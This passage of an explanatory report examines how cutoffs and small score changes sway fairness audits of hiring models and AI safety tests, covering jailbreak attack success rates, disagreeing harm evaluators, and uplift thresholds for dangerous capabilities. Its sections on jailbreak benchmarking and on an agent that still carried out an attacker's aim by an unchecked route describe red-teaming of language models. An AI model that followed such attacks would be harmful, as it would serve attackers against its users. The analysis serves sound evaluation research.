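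A multiverse analysis need not require much computation. A random 1% of the 61,440 combinations identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set, and evaluating a finished model in several ways requires no retraining. For an employer choosing between X and Y, an auditor could list the cutoffs the employer might use and report both tools' impact ratios at each. The auditor would have to settle on that list before seeing the results, because a company could otherwise manipulate this analysis too, by leaving out the cutoffs at which its tool does badly.

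## How small changes in a score flip decisions near the cutoff

A decision can also change when the cutoff stays fixed but the scores move slightly. A language model may score the same application differently each time it runs, and a model can give slightly different scores on different computer chips. Most people score too far from the cutoff for this to matter, but those close to it may get a different decision.

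### When a decision flips

Suppose a system selects everyone who scores at least *t*, and a person's score changes from *s* to *s* + *δ*. The decision flips only if the cutoff lies between the old score and the new one, which requires

|*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|.

The number of decisions that flip in a group depends on how large the score changes are and how many of the group's scores lie near the cutoff. The effect on the group's selection rate also depends on the direction of the changes.

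In a hypothetical example, a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, with a cutoff of 60. Near the cutoff, group A has about 10 people at each point of the scale and group B has 30.

| Change in scores | Decisions flipped, A and B | Selected, A and B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 300 and 250 | 0.83 |
| Everyone loses a point | 10 and 30 | 290 and 220 | 0.76 |
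| Everyone gains a point | 10 and 30 | 310 and 280 | 0.90 |
| Half gain a point, half lose one | 10 and 30 | 300 and 250 | 0.83 |

Subtracting one point from everyone's score has the same effect as raising the cutoff by one point, and here it makes the tool fail the four-fifths rule. If the changes are random, the ratio of the groups' selection rates stays the same on average. However, 40 people still get a different decision, and 30 of them are in group B.

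Groups in real datasets also differ in how close their scores are to the cutoff. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examined how predictions change between models that are almost equally accurate. In the German Credit dataset and a health dataset, the disadvantaged group had more scores near the 0.5 cutoff, so its predictions flipped more often. In the Adult dataset, the disadvantaged group's scores tended to be farther from the cutoff.

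Scores near the cutoff also complicate an audit's statistics. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) develops confidence intervals for gaps between groups. When a cutoff turns scores into decisions, its method must assume that few people score close to it, because otherwise small errors in estimating scores would change too many decisions.

Small score changes can also alter the text a language model writes. When the model picks the highest-scoring word (or part of a word) at each step, the runner-up's score acts as the cutoff. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models with two 16-bit number formats that round differently. The two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts, and whether a word changed depended mainly on how close the top two scores were.

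### Changing only the arithmetic

Zhang and Chu (*Same Model, Different People*, 2026) tested whether such rounding errors can change a fairness audit. They kept the model, records and cutoff fixed and varied only how the computer carried out the calculation. The records covered income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. The models were two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, and three conventional types, including a small neural network.

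The smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as in much more precise 64-bit arithmetic. TF32, a faster setting that rounds more coarsely, flipped 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, all close to the cutoff. The decisions for only 22 records flipped on both chips, so the chip partly determined which decisions changed.

None of the 312 verdicts changed under the tests Zhang and Chu planned, which gave every record equal weight. When they later weighted the census records to represent California's population, TF32 raised one gap above the passing cutoff of 0.05, from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on the other.

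Rounding errors can also favor one group. The default setting on an Apple chip cuts off extra digits instead of rounding them, which raised the neural network's scores near the cutoff in the employment task. All 31 flips turned a rejection into a selection, and 27 of the 31 people were men, because men's scores near the cutoff rose more than twice as much as women's. Zhang and Chu present this as an illustration of the mechanism and not as a disparity, since only 31 of 75,763 records flipped.

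### Lower-precision versions of a model

Companies commonly run language models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which is cheaper. Doing so can also round the model's weights and often involves different software, so Zhang and Chu attribute the effects to the whole setup, not to arithmetic alone.

The changed verdicts were easiest to interpret for an 8-bit version of the 24-billion-parameter model, which was used to predict who has a job. It flipped 2,156 of 20,000 decisions, and 2,044 of those flips selected someone the 32-bit version had rejected. The share of people selected rose from 45% to 54%, and women's selection rate rose more than men's.

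The audit applied a pass line of 0.05 to two gaps between men and women. The demographic-parity gap is the difference in selection rates. The equalized-odds gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger.

| How the auditor compares the versions | Demographic-parity gap, 32-bit and 8-bit | Equalized-odds gap, 32-bit and 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff, as planned | 0.0567 and 0.0417 | 0.0515 and 0.0394 |
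| Same number of people selected | 0.0567 and 0.0541 | 0.0515 and 0.0481 |
| Same cutoff, with survey weights | 0.0550 and 0.0478 | 0.0353 and 0.0271 |

In the planned comparison, the 32-bit version fails both tests and the 8-bit version passes both. But the 8-bit version raised most people's scores, which had much the same effect as lowering the cutoff. When both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version fails the demographic-parity test. It still passes the equalized-odds test, but chance could explain the change in the equalized-odds gap. With survey weights, the 32-bit version already passes the equalized-odds test, and chance could explain the fall in the demographic-parity gap. Zhang and Chu conclude that whether a version passes depends on how the comparison is set up, not that the 8-bit version is fairer.

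With a capacity limit, the number of people selected would have stayed the same, but some of the people would have changed. In the readmission task, Zhang and Chu had the smaller language model flag the 1,994 hospital stays with the highest predicted risk. The 8-bit version of that model flagged the same number of stays, but 232 of them were different.

Lower-precision setups changed pass/fail verdicts only where the 95% sampling interval contained the 0.05 cutoff. Across both language models, logistic regression and the neural network, they changed eight of the 22 such verdicts and none of the other 58. The 32-bit version's demographic-parity gap, for example, was 0.0567, with an interval from 0.043 to 0.070, so another sample of people could also have reversed the verdict.

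Zhang and Chu found one exception when they tried a different cutoff for the smaller model in the employment task. At that cutoff, the 8-bit version flipped 10,214 of 75,763 decisions and reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.074 to 0.046, although the sampling interval for the original gap, 0.065 to 0.081, was entirely above the pass line. That interval shows how much the gap might vary with different people, but it doesn't account for a different version of the model.

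Zhang and Chu say their results do not show that ordinary changes in precision routinely reverse audits. No setup changed a four-fifths verdict, and the 0.05 pass line was a diagnostic value, not a standard of fairness. They used public records, observed no real deployment and do not claim that anyone was harmed. The smaller language model was barely better than chance at predicting readmissions, and they did most of the analysis of sampling intervals after seeing the results. Retraining the neural network with a different random seed had a much larger effect than arithmetic alone. It flipped 3% to 8% of decisions and changed 6 of 60 verdicts, though none of the pass/fail ones.

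### An audit stability protocol

Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor list the chips, software and number formats the audit covers, along with the groups, weights and tests, before scoring anything. The auditor then scores the records at least twice under each setup and publishes the range of every statistic, which they call its stability interval, next to its sampling interval. A verdict is numerically robust if every run gives the same answer.

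In the 24-billion-parameter model's employment audit, the demographic-parity gap ranged from 0.0567 to 0.0568 when only the arithmetic changed, and every run failed. Across all five setups, the gap ranged from 0.0417 to 0.0568, so the verdict depended on the setup. The auditor would have to audit the setup the company uses or restrict which setups it may use.

As in a multiverse analysis, the auditor, not the company, has to control the list. But the auditor can't verify the setup of a model that runs on someone else's servers. The protocol can also require much more computing time. For the larger model, 32-bit scoring took 22.5 times as much as 16-bit scoring. Since changing only the arithmetic changed almost no verdicts, most of the benefit probably comes from auditing the version the company actually uses and repeating the audit when that version changes.

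### Repeated runs of hiring models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which adds more noise to their scores than rounding does. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* measured the effect on hiring by having four models score 572 CVs for 11 jobs, seven times each. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general-purpose language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing text. A CV that scored 50 or more counted as a fit for the job, and the five highest-scoring CVs for each job formed a shortlist.

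| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score (standard deviation) | Labels that changed | Shortlist places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |

A label counts as changed in a run if it differs from the label that CV received most often. The shortlist is the five CVs with the highest average scores over all seven runs, and a place on it counts as changed in a run if the CV holding it drops out of that run's top five.

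The shortlists were much less stable than the labels, partly because the percentages are shares of different totals. Luna's 5.6% is a share of all the CVs, including many that scored far from 50, while its 29.6% is a share of the 55 shortlist places, where a candidate may be only slightly ahead of the person in sixth place. The language models also used coarser scales, which produced more ties for the last shortlist place.

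The cutoff of 50 was just the middle of the scale, so the researchers recalculated the labels at every whole number from 5 to 95. Luna was the least stable model at every cutoff, with at most 6.0% of labels changed. Labels changed most often when many CVs scored near the cutoff, as expected from the inequality. JEV was more stable than Sol at every cutoff from 22 to 73. Outside that range, few CVs scored near the cutoff, and Sol was at least as stable as JEV at 23 cutoffs. Someone could therefore make Sol look as stable as JEV by choosing one of those 23.

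When a label flips at 50, the model's own recommendation may stay the same. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked language models to score résumés and recommend whether to shortlist them. The cutoff that best matched a model's own recommendations ranged from 53 to 73 across models.

A model can be stable but inaccurate. Laya gave each CV the same score every time, but its AUC was 0.52 on a separate set of CVs with known answers, barely better than guessing.

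### How noise can imitate or hide bias

The researchers also added a line such as "Gender: Female" to each CV and scored it again. With Luna, "Gender: Female" and "Gender: Male" each displaced 37% of shortlisted candidates, and rescoring unchanged CVs displaced about 30%. Without those comparisons, the result for "Gender: Female" would look like severe discrimination. With Sol, the demographic edits displaced 4% to 15% of candidates, fewer than the 18% displaced by reruns alone.

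Noise can also hide a real effect. The study found no statistically significant effect of demographic edits on average scores or ranks for Luna or Sol, but it found several for JEV, even though JEV's largest average effect was only 0.37 points. JEV's scores vary so little between runs that the study could detect even tiny effects. An auditor who counted only significant findings would rate the two noisier models as fairer.

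Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how much a real effect adds to the flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when only the description of a person changes. Let *δ* be the effect of the new description on the probability of a yes. Then

expected flip rate = average flip rate in reruns + *δ*².

Suppose a medical AI system prescribes an opioid to a patient in 50% of runs when the record describes a man, and in 60% when the same record describes a woman. Two runs of the man's record disagree 50% of the time, and two runs of the woman's record disagree 48% of the time. The flip rate, which is how often a run of the man's record disagrees with a run of the woman's, is also 50%. It equals the average of the two rerun rates (49%) plus the square of the difference in prescription rates (0.1², or 1%). An auditor who compared the flip rate only with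 reruns of the man's record would find no difference.

The auditor can detect the effect by checking which way the decisions flip. Among 1,000 such patients, the two versions would lead to different decisions for about 500. Only the woman would get the drug in about 300 of these, and only the man in about 200. An imbalance this large would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000. The test can miss effects that run in opposite directions for different patients and cancel out.

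Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often six models' decisions flipped between reruns of sixteen invented medical cases. The average flip rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. Their main model averaged 8.7%, and its results varied across ten runs in 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Taking the majority decision of five runs reduced this model's rate by 39%, but an audit that does this describes an employer's or hospital's decisions only if the employer or hospital does the same.

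### Scores near the cutoff and results near the pass line

Whether flips near the cutoff change an audit's verdict depends on how many there are, which way they move the result, and how close the result is to the pass line. In 11 of the verdicts that Zhang and Chu examined, changes in arithmetic flipped roughly enough decisions to reverse the verdict if every flip had moved the result toward the pass line, but none of the 11 changed. Four verdicts on the conventional models were so close to the pass line that a single flip could have reversed them.

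In the earlier example of twenty applicants, a two-point change in one applicant's score would reverse the audit result. With the cutoff at 65, the impact ratio is exactly 0.80 and the tool passes. If the member of group A who scored 64 had scored 66, the ratio would fall to 0.67 and the tool would fail.

Factories have a similar problem when they approve a manufacturing process only if a quality index reaches 1.33. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) estimated how often sampling error would reverse the verdict for 880 measured features. The chance of a reversal was close to zero for at least half of them, but above 20% for about 8%. Almost all of the instability was in features whose index was within 0.5 of the cutoff.

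Repeating the scoring and averaging the results makes decisions near the cutoff more stable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from auditing a limited number of people. A larger sample reduces that uncertainty and can settle whether an audit result near the pass line is a pass or a fail. It doesn't help an applicant whose score is within a point of the cutoff, because the employer may still interview or reject that person depending on the run.

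## Cutoffs in safety tests of language models

To test a language model's safety, a tester sends it a set of harmful requests, and a grader, usually another language model, scores each answer for how much harm it could do. Answers that score above a cutoff count as harmful, and the share of harmful answers is called the attack success rate. Developers use this rate to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

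### From harm scores to a rate

Suppose the grader scores answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). Model A's answers score 0.6 on 20% of requests, and model B's score 1.0 on 10%. All their other answers score 0.

| Cutoff | Attack success rate, A | Attack success rate, B | Model that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | A |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% | B |

At a cutoff of 0.5, A looks twice as dangerous as B. At 0.9 it looks perfectly safe.

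The average score needs no cutoff, and it makes A look slightly worse (0.12 against 0.10). But an average counts five answers at 0.6 the same as three at 1.0. If an answer at 0.6 repeats facts from an encyclopedia and one at 1.0 gives working instructions, B is more dangerous despite its lower average. The tester has to judge how much worse a 1.0 is than a 0.6, because no statistic can determine this.

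Toxicity rates also depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Classifiers such as Perspective API score a text from 0 to 1, and *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) notes that 0.5 is a common cutoff when nobody has prescribed another. Perspective's score estimates the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. If all of a model's answers score 0.45, its toxicity rate at the 0.5 cutoff is zero, even though by that estimate almost half of readers would find each answer toxic. The same cutoff is also unlikely to suit both a children's website and a news archive, because the relative harm of false alarms and missed toxic texts differs greatly between them.

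Testers often collect several answers to each request, so they need another cutoff for how many answers must be harmful before the request counts. Usually one is enough. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) write in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each answer independently has a 1% chance of counting as harmful, the request counts 1% of the time with one answer and about 60% of the time with 90. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison of two jailbreak methods (attempts to get around a model's safety training) with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first figure came from the highest-scoring of 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer.

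Either way of counting can be legitimate, because a rate based on one answer describes what a casual user would see, while a rate based on many describes what a persistent user could eventually get. But comparing one method's single-answer rate with another's many-answer rate is weak evidence of which method is more effective.

### Evaluators and what they count as harmful

Early tests looked only for refusals. If an answer contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, it counted as harmful. In 2024 a benchmark called StrongREJECT introduced a graded scale, because an answer can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, which scores 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (*s*) and how convincing it is (*c*). The score is

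(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

which runs from 0 to 1.

Many researchers then turn this score back into a yes or a no. If they count an answer as harmful when it scores above 0.5, its two ratings must add up to at least 7. An answer with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count, while one with a 3 and a 4 scores 0.625 and does. The formula matters as much as the cutoff. If they instead added the ratings and divided by ten, the answer with two 3s would score 0.6 and count as harmful at the same cutoff.

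Nguyen and colleagues showed that evaluation methods can give very different results for the same answers. They tested eight categories of attack on three models with 50 requests each, and judged the answers with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier and StrongREJECT's instructions. One category had a success rate of 96.0% by the list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 just restated the request.

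The classifier and the StrongREJECT scale both had a cutoff of 0.5, but neither was consistently stricter. For one category of attack, the classifier rated none of the answers harmful, while StrongREJECT's instructions rated 37.3% harmful. A score of 0.5 on one scale therefore has no particular relationship to 0.5 on another. Most of the disagreement in this study probably arises because the evaluators measure different things, and moving a cutoff wouldn't fix that. For example, no cutoff would let a list of refusal phrases identify useless answers.

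Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six automated evaluators against human labels. In the first of two data sets, three people had labeled each of 400 answers as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted "partially successful" as a success. JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often (92.3%). StrongREJECT came second with 89.5%, and HarmBench, a trained classifier, agreed 88.3% of the time.

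Counting partial successes as successes favors lenient evaluators. On JADES's scale from 0 to 1, the published cutoff for success is 0.25, but only scores above 0.75 indicate full success. If Mu had counted partial successes as failures, the 0.25 cutoff would have produced many false alarms, and a stricter evaluator might have performed best.

The second data set makes it less likely that JADES leads because of this choice. People had labeled its 330 answers only as failed or successful, and JADES again matched their labels most often (95.2%). The researchers who built JADES also built the first data set, but the second came from the developers of JailMeter, a rival of JADES.

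Only 73 of those 330 answers were successes, so an evaluator that called every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 85.5% for JailbreakBench's evaluator. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's evaluator counted about 85 answers as harmful, of which 30 were false alarms, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Its labels would give an attack success rate of 26%, close to the 22% from the human labels, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But a developer who used its labels to find and fix harmful answers would often be looking at harmless ones, and would miss some of the harmful ones.

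Evaluator errors can also make equally safe models look different. Let *α* be the true share of a model's answers that are harmful, *t* the evaluator's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. The rate that the tester can expect to report is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's answers are harmful, and the evaluator classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the evaluator has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so it reports that 46% of the answers are harmful. For the second model, those rates are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. Using a lower cutoff for the second model would produce this difference.

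Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two evaluators often misclassified a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend that researchers publish an evaluator's error rates separately for each model. This requires people to label a sample of answers from every model, but without those labels a tester can't tell whether models differ in safety or the evaluator makes different errors on them.

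### Partial answers and degrees of harm

A model may partly comply with a harmful request, for example by giving general information with warnings. A tester with only two categories must count this answer as either a refusal or compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each with different random seeds and settings, and had a language model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

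On average across the models, 24.9% of requests received more than one label. This flip rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. The differences between these rates show which labels the unstable requests received.

| Labels a request received | Share of requests | Flips if partial means compliance | Flips if partial means refusal |
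|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and partial answer only | 13.5% | Yes | No |
| Partial answer and compliance only | 7.1% | No | Yes |
| Both refusal and compliance | 4.3% | Yes | Yes |

A quarter of requests flipped, but the model switched between refusing and fully complying on only 4.3% of requests. In most of the other flips, it switched between refusing and partly answering, and how serious that is depends on what the partial answers contained.

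The attack success rate depends even more on whether partial answers count as refusals or as compliance. In Larsen's analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 83.1% of answers were refusals, 10.9% were partial and 5.9% were compliant, so the rate is 5.9% if partial answers count as refusals and 16.8% if they count as compliance. The ranking of models may depend less on this choice. Gemma 3 looks less safe than Qwen 3 under either rule, but its rate is about seven times Qwen's if partial answers count as refusals and about three times if they count as compliance.

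Larsen also used a cutoff to measure instability, counting a request as unstable if fewer than 80% of the answers had the same label. Larsen called this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary" and published the results for five values between 70% and 90%. Gemma 3 had the fewest unstable requests at all five and Llama 3.1 the second fewest, while the two Qwen models swapped places between 75% and 80%. The results fit in one small table and let readers see which parts of the ranking depend on the cutoff.

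*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combined results from six benchmarks, four of which use language models as judges. On those four, an answer counted as safe only if the judge gave it the highest safety grade, so a slightly careless answer and a complete set of dangerous instructions both counted as unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that this discards information about severity. They chose this rule because several of the benchmarks already had only two grades, and because their statistical model is simpler with two.

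Those are reasonable grounds for finding a small set of questions that ranks models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, which was their purpose, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. On one of the benchmarks, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, so only the few remaining failures separate them, and a developer would want to know whether those failures were careless or catastrophic.

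Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded the severity of attacks on AI agents that can send email and manage files. The scale has seven levels, from no harmful effect to a chain of increasingly harmful actions. One safeguard lowered an agent's attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes in the top two levels rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks the safeguard failed to stop became more dangerous.

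The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The agent had 50 episodes with the safeguard and 50 without, and a difference as large as one against three would arise by chance more than half the time. The fall from 48% to 40% could easily be chance too. The study does give a convincing example of a yes-or-no test missing a successful attack. With another safeguard, the measured attack success rate was zero, but in one episode the agent still did what the attacker wanted, by a route that the benchmark's success test didn't check.

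### The case for yes-or-no grades

The main arguments for yes-or-no grades are that they are more consistent and that other people can check them more easily. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give both reasons in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*. They had a language model judge replies to people in crisis on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply asked about the risk of suicide or self-harm. A reviewer who disagrees with that grade can check whether the reply asked about the risk, whereas it is hard to say what would make a grade of 3 out of 5 wrong.

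The method agreed with experts more closely than earlier methods, with correlations above 0.45 compared with 0.1 to 0.2. However, it also gave the judge examples of how experts reason, so the improvement can't be credited to the yes-or-no grades alone.

Larsen's data allow a more direct test of consistency because two language models labeled the same 35,005 answers. The table compares their agreement under the original three labels with their agreement if the answers each model labeled partial were moved into one of the other two categories. Kappa is 0 when the models agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly.

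| Labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, partial answer, compliance | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| Partial counts as compliance | 92.2% | 0.72 |
| Partial counts as refusal | 94.2% | 0.55 |

In both cases, the judges agree more often with two labels than with three. But counting partial answers as refusals produces the highest agreement and the lowest kappa, because so few answers remain in the other category that the two judges would agree 87% of the time by chance. Measured by kappa, two labels make these judges more consistent only when the cutoff separates refusals from all other answers, probably because it is easier to recognize a refusal than to decide how much help counts as full compliance.

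Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) also found in *When No Benchmark Exists* that consistency depends on where the cutoff is. Their judges graded conversations on a five-point severity scale. The more capable judges often differed on the exact grade, usually by one step, but rarely on whether a failure was critical. The smallest judge was much less reliable, giving a low-severity or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that the strongest judge placed in the two most severe grades.

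The cutoff gives a yes-or-no answer about critical failures, but Gautam and colleagues also publish the average severity because the two measures can lead to different conclusions. They compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes. On scenarios about language, the two models' average scores were close, but Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the full set of scenarios, Borealis had better average scores and fewer critical failures at every size.

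Yes-or-no grades work best for narrow questions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, consider them adequate for checking whether a particular step is present but poor for grading the quality of a recommendation. Cai and colleagues use five questions that fit this advice and add up the answers, so the final score still has six levels. That total can hide a serious omission, since a reply to a suicidal person could score 4 out of 5 without including a question about suicide. A tester can avoid this by publishing the answer to each question along with the total.

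### All-or-nothing scoring of capabilities

Safety tests also measure a model's abilities, such as whether it can complete a long technical task that could be dangerous if misused. Many of these tests give credit only for a completely correct result. If a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*, the model completes it with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
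|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% raises the success rate for the whole task by only three percentage points, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55. Someone who saw only the whole-task rates might think the model had suddenly learned the task, when its success rate per step had been rising all along.

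All-or-nothing scoring can also give false reassurance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task. If it attempts the task 20 times, there is a 56% chance that it never completes all ten steps, and the tester would then report a success rate of zero. Counting the completed steps would show how close the model is to succeeding.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring cutoffs explain why many abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. They found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures. One gave credit only when the answer matched the correct one exactly, and the other gave credit only when the model assigned the correct option the highest probability.

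"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored arithmetic problems answered by GPT-3 family models. When only a completely correct number counted, accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and then rose sharply, but performance improved smoothly with size when answers were scored by how many changes they needed to become correct. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance, so part of the apparent jump came from having too few problems to detect rare successes.

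Some jumps in performance remain under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve. For multiple-choice questions, the pattern remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the options.

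The two results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they didn't claim that every jump arises this way. A tester who sees a sudden rise should rescore the same answers with partial credit. If the rise becomes gradual, the all-or-nothing rule probably produced it. If the rise is still sudden, forecasts that extend a smooth curve from smaller models could miss a real change.

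All-or-nothing scoring is right when a partial result is no use, as with a computer program that has to run unattended. It is less suitable for measuring how much a model helps a person, who may be able to supply the step that the model gets wrong. The formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the model can't go back to correct a mistake. An agent that checks its own work could finish the whole task far more often than its first-attempt success rate at each step would suggest.

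### Pass lines for dangerous capabilities

AI developers use safety tests to decide how strongly to protect a new model, which requires a cutoff score. Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4 measured uplift, or how much the model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

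According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the group with only internet access scored 25% ± 13% on average and the group with the model scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Based on its threat modeling, Anthropic believed that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

The measured uplift is below the lower cutoff of 2.8, but the groups are too small to show that the true uplift is also below it. The ± figures imply the most precision if they are standard deviations. Even then, a 95% confidence interval with nine people per group would run from roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

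The ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. The group with Claude scored 38 points higher than the internet-only group. If the averages had been 88% and 50%, the same gain would have been an uplift of only 1.76. Because no plan can score above 100%, an internet-only average of 25% limits the uplift to 4. This trial therefore could not have reached the upper cutoff, however capable the model was. A cutoff based on the score, or on the gain in points, would not have had this limit.

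Anthropic did not treat the result as a pass and released the model with the stricter protections of its AI Safety Level 3. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic chose these protections because it could no longer clearly rule out the level of risk they were designed for, so the decision didn't depend on whether the measured uplift was 2.53 or 2.9. This is a sensible way to handle a result near a cutoff when one error is much worse than the other. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy some users, while missing a real danger could lead to deaths.

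A year later, Anthropic was setting its thresholds by the kind of weapon a model could help with. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it does not reach "CB-2", which concerns novel ones. The distinction makes sense because a novel weapon could be harder to detect or treat, but it is harder to put into numbers than a rubric score. Trials still inform such judgments. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports expert testing, automated tests and two uplift trials under separate headings. One trial covered a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic biology scenario.

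Anthropic describes the verdict on CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only that the model was below the cutoff would leave out both points. Outsiders can check whether the verdict of the Opus 4 trial changes with a cutoff of 2 or 3, but the CB-2 verdict is an overall judgment, so they depend on the developer to say how close the model came.

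## Measures over all cutoffs, and cutoffs justified by a decision

An auditor can avoid an arbitrary cutoff by using a measure that covers every possible cutoff, or by basing the cutoff on the decision that the scores will inform. A measure over all cutoffs is easy to calculate because it needs no information about the decision, but it may include cutoffs that would never be used.

### Six measures on the same twenty applicants

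Suppose the employer in the example of twenty applicants could select any number of them, always taking the highest scorers. There would be twenty possible cutoffs, each giving an impact ratio for group B. Filippi and colleagues propose two ways to summarize these ratios. The average impact ratio is their mean, 0.75. The share of cutoffs that pass, meaning those with a ratio of at least 0.8, is 11 out of 20, or 55%. The researchers use 0.8 as the pass line for both measures, so the tool fails both.

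The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap in selection rates at any cutoff *c*:

*D* = max |*S*<sub>A</sub>(*c*) − *S*<sub>B</sub>(*c*)|.

In the example, the largest gap is 20 percentage points, and it occurs at the median and at four other cutoffs. Statisticians use the largest gap to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. With only twenty people, a gap of this size is not evidence of a difference. If the tool ranked them at random, the largest gap would be at least 20 points 99% of the time.

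Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, use the average gap instead of the largest. They prove that the average of |*S*<sub>A</sub>(*c*) − *S*<sub>B</sub>(*c*)| over all cutoffs, each equally likely, equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In the example, we pair the highest scorer in A with the highest in B (94 and 91), the second with the second (88 and 83), and so on. The ten differences average 7.3 points, so if the employer picked a cutoff at random from 0 to 100, the gap in selection rates would average 7.3 percentage points.

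The other two measures also use information about who would do the job well. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, introduced ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. They designed it for predicting which students will drop out of online courses, because teachers may use the same prediction for several kinds of help and so have no single cutoff. In the hiring example, the curves differ over two ranges of false positive rates. From 0 to 20%, the true positive rate is 60% in group A and 20% in group B. From 40% to 60%, it is 100% in A and 80% in B. The area between the curves is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12.

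Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, compare people across groups using xAUC, the probability that a capable member of one group scores higher than an incapable member of the other. Capable members of A score higher than incapable members of B in 22 of 25 comparisons (0.88), while capable members of B score higher than incapable members of A in only 18 of 25 (0.72), a difference of 0.16.

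| Measure | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact ratio | Relative selection rate, averaged over every number of hires | 0.75 |
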